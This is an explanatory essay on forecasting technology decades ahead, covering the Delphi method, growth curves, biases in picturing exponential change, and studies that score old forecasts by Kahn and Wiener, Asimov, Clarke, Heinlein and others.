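# Forecasting technology forty years ahead: how to reason about a world unlike the present

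## What does it mean to forecast technology forty years ahead?

Technology forecasting means predicting what tools, materials and processes people will have, how well these will perform and how widely people will use them. The definition in the US National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* covers several separate questions: whether anyone will invent a thing, when, how good it will be, and how fast it will spread. A forecaster can be right about some of these and wrong about others. For example, AT&T offered a working video telephone in the 1960s, but video calls became common only about forty years later.

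The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used "long-range" for horizons of ten to fifty years. They thought that people plan with reasonable confidence over a day or a year, that extending recent trends usually gives fairly reliable results over five to ten years, and that forecasters rely increasingly on judgment beyond that. Forty years is near the far end of their ten-to-fifty-year range. Most people who run governments and companies today will have retired by then, but many of today's children will be in mid-career, and many of the houses, dams and railways now under construction will still be in use.

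A transformative technology is one that changes how most people live and work, on the scale of farming or industry. Many inventions make fortunes and change habits without coming close to that. The category matters to forecasters mainly because a transformative technology would upset forecasts about everything else. Anyone who projects employment, energy use or military strength forty years ahead implicitly assumes that no such technology will arrive in that time.

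### How the field began

Modern technology forecasting grew out of military planning. In September 1944 General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, asked the aeronautical engineer Theodore von Kármán to set aside the current war and "look into the future twenty years" (*Toward New Horizons*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Von Kármán recruited 33 academic colleagues, and they delivered their report in 1945. In *Harnessing the Genie*, Gorn (1988) counts four successor reports up to 1986, roughly one a decade, each looking one to three decades ahead. The Air Force also created RAND, a research organisation in California, where Herman Kahn developed his scenarios of nuclear war and other staff devised the Delphi method.

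Delphi collects expert opinion through repeated anonymous questionnaires. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, explained why RAND wanted an alternative to committees. Studies of small groups had found that whoever talks most tends to sway the result, that this influence has no significant correlation with competence, and that group pressure encourages compromise. In Delphi, the experts never meet. They send in estimates, typically of the year by which they expect some development. The organisers return a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. Experts far from the median give their reasons, the organisers circulate those reasons without names, and everyone may revise their estimates.

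Gordon and Helmer's study was the best-known early use of the Delphi method. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire (42 of these were RAND staff or consultants), and took six panels through four rounds at intervals of about two months. Answers could change a lot between rounds. When the panel on scientific breakthroughs first estimated when the use of drugs to change personality would be widespread and socially accepted, the median was 2050. It fell to 2000 in the next round and 1983 in the one after. The organisers had reworded the question in the meantime and the panel's membership had shifted somewhat, so it is hard to say how much of that 67-year change came from panellists learning from the process.

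Dalkey's own tests leave the same doubt. In one, 23 people answered twenty factual questions, saw the group's results and answered again. A control group of 11 answered twice without feedback, and on most questions their answers converged about as much and ended up about as accurate. In another, anonymous questionnaires did slightly better than structured face-to-face discussion, though the second round of answers was more accurate than the fourth. Both tests used facts that somebody could look up. For dates decades away, Dalkey acknowledged that he could report only that opinions converge.

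The method spread anyway. In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) described public and private planners looking further ahead than usual during the 1960s. Linstone and Turoff, editors of a Delphi handbook, guessed in 1974 that the number of Delphi studies might already have reached 1,000. A later critical review from RAND noted examples in Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. In *Has Futurism Failed?*, Rejeski and Olson say the wider movement to study the future peaked in the United States around 1980. They blame its decline on failed prophecies, politicised forecasts and a new distrust of government planning.

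### A date, a probability and a scenario

Gordon and Helmer's report contains three kinds of statement that readers often confuse: dates, probabilities and descriptions of future worlds. It gives 1986 as the date for controlled thermonuclear power, meaning usable energy from nuclear fusion. It puts the median probability of another major war at 10% within ten years and 25% within twenty-five, though a later passage gives the second figure as 20%. Three short chapters describe the worlds of 1984, 2000 and 2100 in prose.

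A dated prediction names an event and a time, so anyone can check it when the time comes. No fusion plant was selling electricity in 1986, and none is in 2026. The panel's date of 1986 was less definite than a dated prediction. It was the median of the years by which each expert saw an even chance of success, and a quarter of the panel put that year at 2000 or later. A flat prediction of "fusion by 1986" was wrong, but this one case is only weak evidence against someone who gave it even odds.

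A forecast stated as a probability is harder to prove wrong. No war on the scale the panel had in mind broke out by 1989, which is consistent with a forecast of 25%, but also with one of 2% or 60%. Only a collection of such forecasts, scored together, can show whether the forecaster has any skill.

A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, which may or may not come with a probability. Gordon and Helmer's scenario for 1984 has a permanent base on the Moon, crewed flights past Mars and Venus, automatic translation and personality drugs in general use. They worded it as a prediction ("will have been established"), which is seriously misleading because a list of individually likely events can be very unlikely as a whole. If ten independent developments each have an even chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about one in a thousand. In practice such developments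 are not independent, and some of those on the list were better than even bets, but the whole list is still less likely than its individual items suggest. Gordon and Helmer were more careful about 2100, offering their list only as what a number of thoughtful people found conceivable.

They also proposed using "predicting" for naming a single future and "forecasting" for mapping out several. The distinction did not catch on. The National Academies, for example, define a technology forecast as a prediction. Readers therefore usually need to look at what a forecaster committed to, whatever the label.

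It is also hard to know how to judge a forty-year forecast before the forty years are up. The National Academies put usefulness ahead of accuracy, so they count a forecast as successful if the decisions people base on it turn out better than the ones they would have made without it. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* proposes a different test: whether a forecast helps people separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. This second test has the advantage that people can partly apply it right away, whereas the National Academies concede that only hindsight can settle whether a decision was good.

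### From 1986 to 2026

A forty-year forecast made in 1986 would have had to describe 2026. The US Air Force was attempting something similar at the time. Gorn describes how its Project Forecast II, with an estimated budget of $4 million and 107 panel members, sifted through about 2,000 short proposals for future technologies in the months around the start of 1986. Its leaders asked for unorthodox ideas, but they rejected some outside proposals as too advanced to be practical, and they found that defence contractors mostly sent in cautious extensions of what they already sold. The project looked only twenty years ahead, half the distance to 2026. Its technology panels began with a briefing on the Soviet threat, and the Soviet Union dissolved about six years later.

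A forecaster aiming at 2026 would have needed to foresee, at a minimum:

- the World Wide Web, and with it search engines, online shopping and social media;
- a pocket device that serves as telephone, camera, map, television and bank, in the hands of most of the world's adults;
- the sequencing of the human genome, practical gene editing, and vaccines made from messenger RNA;
- solar panels and lithium-ion batteries cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels in many uses;
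- software that converses in ordinary language and writes working programs;
- the end of the Cold War and China's rise to become the world's largest manufacturer.

Much of the technology behind today's devices already existed in 1986. Motorola was selling a handheld mobile phone, the first GPS satellites were in orbit, and American universities were connecting their computers to one another. That year, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the procedure engineers still use to train neural networks. A forecaster would have found it hard to predict which of these technologies would combine and how cheap they would become. Intel's 386 processor, new in late 1985, had 275,000 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion across two joined chips, roughly 750,000 times as many.

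Other things have hardly changed since 1986. Airliners cruise at about the same speed, and passengers can no longer fly supersonic, as they could then on Concorde. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Fossil fuels still supply the bulk of the world's energy. Wheat, rice and maize remain the staple crops, builders still work mainly with concrete, steel, brick and timber, and children still sit in classrooms with one teacher at the front. A forecaster who expected everything to change as fast as transistors did would have been wrong about most of the physical world.

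The exercise relies on hindsight because it picks out the technologies that turned out to matter. Someone in 1986 faced a much longer list of candidates, and many that looked just as promising ended up mattering little.

### Four shapes of change

The transistor and the airliner developed along differently shaped paths, and over forty years the shape of the path matters more than almost anything else.

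Suppose a quantity starts at 100. If it grows linearly, by a fixed amount of, say, 3 a year, it reaches 220 in year 40. If it grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage of, say, 3% a year, it reaches about 326. In exponential growth the doubling time stays the same, here a little over 23 years, but it can be much shorter. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles twenty times in forty years, growing to about a million times its original size.

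A logistic curve is an S-curve that begins like exponential growth and levels off at a ceiling. According to the National Academies, forecasters fit S-curves to new technologies to estimate when a product is nearing maturity and a successor may replace it.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity rises. Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The infinite series 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 40 years, so the quantity would double infinitely many times before year 40. If it starts at 100, a smooth curve through these points is 4,000 ÷ (40 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed, and the curve reaches infinity at t = 40. No physical quantity can do that, so any real process that follows such a curve must depart from it before that date. The formula can't be used to predict what happens instead. Curves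 of this kind are one source of the idea of a technological singularity, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made famous in a 1993 essay.

The table follows each path from 100. The logistic column starts out doubling every two years and has a ceiling of 100,000.

| Year | Adds 3 a year | Grows 3% a year | Doubles every 2 years | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
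| 10 | 130 | 134 | 3,200 | 3,100 | 133 |
| 20 | 160 | 181 | 102,400 | 50,600 | 200 |
| 30 | 190 | 243 | 3.3 million | 97,000 | 400 |
| 40 | 220 | 326 | 105 million | 99,900 | infinite |

In the row for year 10, the logistic path is only 3% below the pure exponential, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide, but by year 40 the two differ by a factor of about a thousand. Three different processes that have grown slowly so far stand at 130, 133 and 134 in year 10, and the hyperbolic path trails steady 3% growth for about the first eleven years. Someone choosing between these curves in year 10 could not do it well from the numbers alone, and would need some account of what drives the growth and what might stop it.

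### Base rates and the no-change forecast

Two simple benchmarks help to check elaborate forecasts. The first is the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. Gordon and Helmer's war panel, for example, could have started by counting world wars. There had been two in the fifty years before 1964. If such wars occur at random at a steady rate, that implies about a one-in-three chance of another within ten years. But there had been only two in the roughly 150 years since the defeat of Napoleon, which implies about 13% within ten years and 28% within twenty-five, close to the panel's estimates of 10% and 25%. The calculation is easy, but people can disagree about which period of the past is comparable.

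A no-change forecast is a prediction that something will stay as it is now. It sets a minimum standard even if nobody believes it, because a forecasting method that cannot beat it adds nothing. A no-change forecast made in 1986 would have been nearly impossible to beat for the speed of airliners, but useless for the number of transistors on a chip.

A forecaster can also choose what to hold constant. In the example of 3% growth, someone who assumes the level will stay at 100 misses the outcome by 226. Someone who assumes it will keep rising by 3 a year, as it just did, misses by 106. Someone who assumes the growth rate will stay the same gets it right. All three assume that something about the present will persist for forty years.

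## Why do people expect the future to look like the present?

People often don't notice which parts of the present their forecasts hold constant. Three such errors are common in forecasts of the distant future.

One mistake is to assume that a price, a speed or a lifespan will be about the same in forty years as it is now. Hardly anyone would defend this assumption openly, but planners make it when they leave out the possibility of change. A government that budgets for pensions using today's life expectancy is forecasting, probably without meaning to, that forty years of medicine won't change how long people live.

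People also assume that a rate of change will stay constant, but they first have to decide which rate is the present one. A Hudson Institute essay gives the example of a country whose economy grew by 2% a year for a long time and by 6% a year over the last decade. Over forty years, 2% growth makes an economy a little over twice as large, and 6% makes it about ten times as large. The essay recommends asking what caused the faster decade, since a country catching up with richer ones may slow down again. Rates can also fall sharply. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* points out that travellers went from steam trains to jet airliners between 1900 and 1960, but sixty years later they were still flying in jets, which had become more crowded.

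The last of the three is to change one technology and hold society fixed. The same article describes many science fiction stories of the 1950s in which people run galactic empires with the social arrangements of Eisenhower's America, and the heroes still smoke. This gets technology wrong as well as manners, because inventions change how people live. The contraceptive pill, which US regulators approved in 1960, helped many women plan long careers. The stories are weak evidence of what their writers expected, though, because they were written to entertain, and a familiar household makes a strange planet easier to follow.

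### Growth that people fail to picture

One way people misjudge rates is by treating exponential growth as if it were linear, an error psychologists have studied for fifty years. In the best-known experiment, from 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a rapidly growing series and asked them to extend it by intuition. In one such series, the values for five successive years are 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the value five years later should be about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct figure.

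*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarises the 1975 results with a simple model. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people answer as though it were y = (α · e^(βb))^x. Someone who saw the growth correctly would have α and β equal to 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

In the series above, b is 1, so the true value multiplies by 2.7 each year. A person with α at 1 and β at 0.20 multiplies by only 1.22 each year and predicts about 400. With α at 1.1, the prediction is about 650. A straight line, which adds the last yearly rise of 93 five more times, gives 613. Under the model, a typical answer is therefore roughly the same as a straight-line forecast.

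The 1975 study has come in for severe criticism. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and treats it as a case of experienced researchers underestimating exponential growth themselves. Its exact figures probably deserve little weight. The general finding is much sturdier, because other researchers have obtained it with different people and different questions:

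- Mother Jones (2009) and Econlib (2009) both reported on a study that asked how much an economy would grow in 25 years at 5% a year. The answer is about 239%. Around 90% of participants guessed too low, and only 10–15% came between half and double the true figure. Experts also erred, though by less.
- In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over forty years. At 5% interest, a single deposit triples in that time if the interest is the same amount each year, but grows sevenfold if it compounds.
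- In March 2020 US coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans saw the growth as largely linear even while they were living through it.

People extend straight lines much more accurately than exponential curves. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that their extensions of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased. Researchers have disagreed about the mental process that leads people to underestimate exponential growth, but Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, already described the underestimation as well documented.

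More data does not seem to correct people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978). Knowing about the bias does not seem to correct it either. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), 83% of one group and 91% of another expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but the participants went on to show the bias themselves.

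Rephrasing the question helps more. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series instead of rising ones, such as the land available per person instead of the number of people per square mile. The errors shrank considerably, and the best quarter of the students got the answers about right. The correct answer for a falling series lies between the last value and zero, rather than far beyond any number on the page as it does for a rising series. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found a much smaller bias when they described growth by its doubling time. A technology forecaster can use both methods, for example by asking how often the price of a calculation halves.

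It's unclear how much of this applies to professional forecasters. The students in Utrecht had 30 seconds per problem and were told not to use formal mathematics, whereas a professional can do the calculation in a spreadsheet. A professional may still doubt the result, sometimes with good reason. Schonger and Sele note that most or all of these processes run up against a ceiling, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better. If growth had followed the logistic path in the earlier table, someone who doubted the exponential answer of 105 million and guessed a million would have been much closer than someone who did the exponential calculation correctly.

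### The end of history illusion

To test whether people think they have finished changing, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. In the first study, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire. Half then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that 18-year-olds and 28-year-olds, for example, were both describing the decade between those ages.

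At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. Two more studies found the same for core values (2,717 people) and for tastes (7,130 people). The study of tastes asked about plain facts such as the name of a best friend, which people are unlikely to misremember. In a final experiment with 170 people, participants would overpay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time.

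Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on participants' memories of themselves when it needed data on actual change. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, a gap between remembered and predicted change could appear even if their predictions are accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this with data from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. They compared each pair of results using a correlation, where a higher number means less change. The correlation was 0.52 for the Americans' actual scores, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. This suggests that people remembered past change accurately but predicted too little future change.

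This check is weaker than it appears. The Americans took a different test from the main sample, who came largely through a French television show's website. People also answer a questionnaire slightly differently each time, even if they haven't changed. That noise lowers the Americans' figure of 0.52, but it has less effect when someone fills in both versions in one sitting. So the Americans probably changed less than 0.52 suggests, which would make the predictions more accurate and the memories less accurate.

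Expecting less change can also be correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits across the lifespan* (2022), adults aged 18 to 40 said they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but did not expect to become more so. Their expectation fits measurements of openness, which rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. Both remembered and expected change also varied between cultures in experiments described in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019).

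The best recent evidence comes from Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*. They asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, then compared the answers with eight long-running surveys that had followed 166,971 people. Participants rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else on the list. In the surveys, traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. The comparison doesn't rely on memory, and it supports the claim that people underestimate how much personality changes. But the misconception seemed to be unique to personality traits, so it is risky to generalize the illusion to how people see the future. None of these experiments were about technology, and people who expect their own personality to stay the same might still expect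 technology to change a lot.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Experts have their own reasons for expecting too little. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided their mistakes into two types. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons well from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered.

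Clarke's example of failed nerve was the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. At the start of the twentieth century, Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying people long distances. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, using a petrol engine, a wooden frame and cloth. Newcomb had enough imagination to allow that a wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might make flight possible, but he did not believe that engineers could get there with what they already had.

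Clarke's example of failed imagination was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Nobody could visit a star or bring back a sample, so the conclusion seemed safe. Around 1860 Kirchhoff and Bunsen showed that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in light, and astronomers soon began identifying elements in starlight. The example doesn't fit perfectly, because Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped dark lines in sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, though nobody yet knew what they meant.

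The Hudson Institute essay argues that experts doubt long-range forecasts because if they knew how people would do something in the future, they would do it that way now. Someone who checks such a forecast by looking for the steps that lead to it will usually find some missing, and the people who know most about the subject see most clearly which ones. The essay recommends including the past rate of innovation in the trend. An engineer who has watched colleagues overcome ten obstacles in thirty years can reasonably expect them to overcome some of the next ones, without knowing how. The essay also claims that journalists using simple extrapolation have in many cases made better forecasts than skilled scientists, but it gives no figures.

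*Futurism's Track Record*, an online post about old predictions, similarly claims that respectable opinion at any given time "almost always massively underestimates" what will become feasible. The post describes this as an impression from wide reading and says a systematic survey would be better.

Clarke's labels are also much easier to apply in hindsight. Scientists who dismissed perpetual motion machines sounded as stubborn as Newcomb, but they were right. An observer can infer very little from a sceptic's tone about whether something is possible, and learns more by asking whether the objection rests on a law of nature or on the lack of a known method.

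### Does the future have to look like science fiction?

Christine Peterson, then president of the Foresight Nanotech Institute, proposed a rule against cautious forecasting. According to io9's *Future Scenarios that Don't Look Like SciFi Are Wrong*, she told the *Washington Post* that a long-term picture that looks like science fiction might be wrong, but one that doesn't is "definitely wrong". Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii, similarly holds that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous.

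Peterson's rule is trivially true if "wrong" means containing any mistake, since every detailed picture of the world in forty years will contain some. The rule is more interesting if "wrong" means missing most of what matters, and the years from 1986 to 2026 partly support that version. A 1986 forecast that left out a worldwide computer network and software that holds conversations, both science fiction at the time, would have missed some of the biggest changes in how people work. But a forecast that staple foods, building materials and airliner speeds would barely change would have sounded dull and been right. Many specific questions have similarly dull answers, and no-change forecasts have scored strongly in at least one forecasting tournament.

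Peterson's "definitely" is also justified only while technology is changing fast. A French farmer in 1300 who expected the tools, crops and roads of 1340 to be much like his own would have been right. Anyone who applies the rule to the next forty years is assuming that technology will keep changing fast.

Even if the rule is true, it helps very little in choosing between strange futures. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to a dull future, much like the present, and divides the other 90% equally among a hundred strange futures, only one of which can happen. Each strange future then has a 0.9% chance. The world will very probably turn out strange, but the dull future is about eleven times as likely as any particular strange one. If Peterson is right and the dull future is impossible, the chance of each strange future rises only from 0.9% to 1%.

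Someone who says the world of 2066 will astonish us may seem to disagree with someone who says a particular astonishing prediction is unlikely to come true, but both can be right.

In practice, strange futures are not equally likely, and many of the developments in them could happen together. Cheap fusion power does not rule out much longer lives. Someone who wants to give one complete picture of the future more than a 1% chance therefore needs evidence that favours it over the other strange ones, such as a working prototype or a falling cost. A match with an old science fiction story is poor evidence. One commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* points out that Murray Leinster described networked home computers in a story published in 1946. Another replies that magazines printed so much varied science fiction that a reader could find a story to fit almost any invention. Dator accepts that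 some ideas that seem ridiculous deserve the ridicule.

### Revolutions that failed to arrive

People also expect changes that never come. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children could expect electricity "too cheap to meter". Engineers built the reactors, and nuclear power now supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. But nuclear plants are expensive to build, and uranium makes up only a small part of the price of their power, so even free fuel would not have made the electricity free. Long-distance telephone calls did become free, as Scientific American notes.

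Supersonic travel seemed even more certain. In the 1960s Britain and France, the Soviet Union and the United States were all developing supersonic airliners. Boeing designed the 747 so that it could also carry freight, partly because the company expected supersonic aircraft to take over the passenger routes. Congress stopped funding the American project in 1971. Concorde entered service in 1976, but only fourteen flew for airlines, and the last passenger flight was in 2003. Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom led governments to restrict supersonic flights over land.

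A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* gives the airship as another example of a failed forecast. The first prototype flew in the mid-nineteenth century, and factories were producing airships in quantity just before the First World War. Writers at the time predicted that fleets of them would capture cities and sink navies. The commenter attributes the failure to details that were hard to judge in advance, such as wind drag and the strength of the frame.

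In all three cases the machines worked, so the forecasters were right about feasibility, but they were wrong about cost, nuisance or usefulness. This fits the impression described in the post that futurists judge feasibility fairly well but set dates too early and cannot tell which products will make commercial sense. The supersonic forecast was also a persistence error. After sixty years of rising speeds, anyone who assumed the trend would continue would have predicted a faster airliner, but speeds stopped rising.

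Newcomb and Strauss are memorable because they were so badly wrong, in opposite directions. Examples picked for that reason cannot show whether people expect too little change more often than too much. To find out, someone has to choose a set of old forecasts before knowing how they turned out, then score all of them for accuracy.

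## How accurate have technology forecasts made decades ahead been?

Only a few researchers have scored old forecasts in this way. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a review of the evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found that most people arguing for or against their accuracy rely on a few striking examples. He identified only a handful of studies that had scored a large collection of forecasts, and their headline results for long horizons range from 14% to 76% correct. The researchers defined success in very different ways, which probably explains much of the spread.

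### Military forecasts for 2020

The 76% comes from forecasts of military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected five works from 1991 to 2000 that described warfare around 2020: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of a US Army project, and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements about ground warfare, such as a prediction that mortar rounds would be precision guided, and left out anything too vague to check.

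Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged the forecasts about two years before they fell due. They counted a forecast as true if, in any technologically developed country, the system it described had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment. The system did not have to be common or proven in war. Judges could also give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a half-right forecast.

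The average score was 0.76. Statements about collecting, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, while statements about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculated the probability of a gap that large arising by chance in two ways, and the higher result was below 4%.

Some of the predictions took little foresight. By the 1990s it was easy to predict that armies would make wide use of computers on the battlefield, and American forces had already flown drones as scouts in the 1991 Gulf War. A forecast of no change would have got such predictions right, and Kott and Perconti did not count them.

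The gap between the two groups is also partly due to forecasts that contradicted each other, which has nothing to do with how predictable physical technology is. Two of the five works forecast an airborne laser that could destroy other aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on ground or air vehicles. The forecasts disagreed in a similar way about electromagnetic guns, which use electric current to fire a projectile. At most one side of each disagreement could be right, so at most seven of the nine statements about direct-fire weapons could come true. That category had the lowest average, at 0.50.

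### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The same divide between information and everything else appears in a much older list. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which includes 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

According to Muehlhauser (2017), Richard Albright tested the list in a 2002 paper by asking eight experts from industry and universities to rate every item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, and a 4 or 5 a mistake. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule is strict, because a forecast that seven experts rated 2 and one rated 3 would average 2.125 and fail.

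About 45% of the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list were judged accurate. Kott and Perconti report that Albright found roughly 80% accuracy in computing and communications, but less than about 50% in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Albright suggested that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, which gave Kahn and Wiener a trend to follow.

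Whether 45% is a good result depends partly on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They did not give each item a probability, but Muehlhauser inferred one from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. They described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 on, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than that, at least 83 of its 100 items should have come true.

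Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. He also considers a milder reading, in which they gave each forecast a chance of between 65% and 90%, but the 45% that came true is still well below that range. The forecasts were not independent, however. If Kahn and Wiener overestimated the general pace of medical progress, for example, many of their medical forecasts would have failed together. Their list is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than a hundred independent forecasts with the same success rate would be.

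### How 14% and 76% can both be correct

The lowest score comes from a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise. Fye's team collected forecasts that named a year for some technological event. They counted a forecast as successful if it was wrong by no more than 30% of its horizon, so a forecast made 15 years ahead could miss by up to four and a half years in either direction. About 38–39% of forecasts made up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those made eleven or more years ahead did. The team discarded forecasts with horizons above 20 years as outliers, so the 14% figure is not direct evidence about forecasts made forty years ahead.

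Kott and Perconti checked only whether a technology existed by the forecast date, not when it arrived. Fye's rule does consider timing. If someone in 1995 predicted a technology for 2020, the horizon is 25 years, so the rule allows an error of seven and a half years and the technology must arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. The table compares the results of the two tests for different outcomes.

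| The technology arrives in | Does it exist by 2020? (Kott and Perconti) | Is it close to the predicted date? (Fye and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, before the forecast | Yes | No |
| 2005 | Yes | No |
| 2016 | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | No | Yes |
| 2035 | No | No |

A forecaster whose predictions all came true much sooner than expected would score 100% on the existence test and zero on the timing test. The two teams scored different forecasts, so their results don't show how much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the tests and how much from the forecasters or their subjects.

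The right test of a forecast depends on the decision it informs. An army ordering equipment for a particular year needs the date to be roughly right, while a laboratory choosing what to research can use a much less precise forecast. For that purpose, Kott and Perconti tried an even looser test, counting a forecast as correct if it pointed to a field where researchers had made significant advances and were still at work. At least 72 of the 81 forecasts (89%) passed, including some for systems that nobody had yet built.

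### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2014 many journalists praised the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov for a 1964 article describing what 2014 would be like. Kott and Perconti mention the praise but had seen no count of his hits and misses. In 2022 the research firm Arb scored predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, in a study commissioned by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy.

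Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and a common reply was that people are bad at predicting the distant future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he looked for people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it. The three he chose, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, were famous for entertaining stories. This choice reduces the risk of selecting forecasters because they turned out to be right, but may not remove it, because novels whose imagined futures have aged badly may be less likely to stay in print.

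Arb gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and excluded their novels and short stories. Its staff and contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The table gives the results for horizons of thirty years or more. Karnofsky left the ambiguous predictions out of his percentages, while the last column counts them all as wrong.

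| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged that the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky was more favourable. He thought Asimov's correct predictions were detailed and hard to foresee, such as his 1964 prediction that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He found Clarke solid but less striking, and Heinlein unserious.

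Arb graded each prediction for difficulty to test whether the correct ones were merely obvious. On the hardest predictions, again leaving out ambiguous cases, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Oddly, Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on these than on all their predictions together. This could be chance, since the numbers are small, but the grading may also be at fault. The scorers knew what had happened and labelled the highest grade "prescient", which may have made them reluctant to give it to predictions that failed.

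### Dan Luu's much lower scores

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a far more negative conclusion. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and read their predictions strictly as written. Many were too vague or too far in the future to score. Of those he could score, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

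Luu blames these results on a few habits. Many of the futurists applied one big idea, such as ever-faster computing, to subjects they barely understood. They treated exponential trends as certain and seldom examined their own failures. A forecaster could also predict a trend correctly and still get its consequences wrong. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become much cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many. He also expected mobile phones to spread even faster than they did, which should have made him doubt that conclusion.

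For contrast, Luu looked at people with deep knowledge of their field. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, mostly about five to ten years ahead, and got about half right. Luu was also impressed by how well Microsoft's leaders had foreseen the importance of the web in the 1990s. This comparison is much weaker evidence than his scores for the futurists. He chose the successful forecasters from memory, as he acknowledges. Their horizons were also shorter, and the Microsoft memos had no dates he could score.

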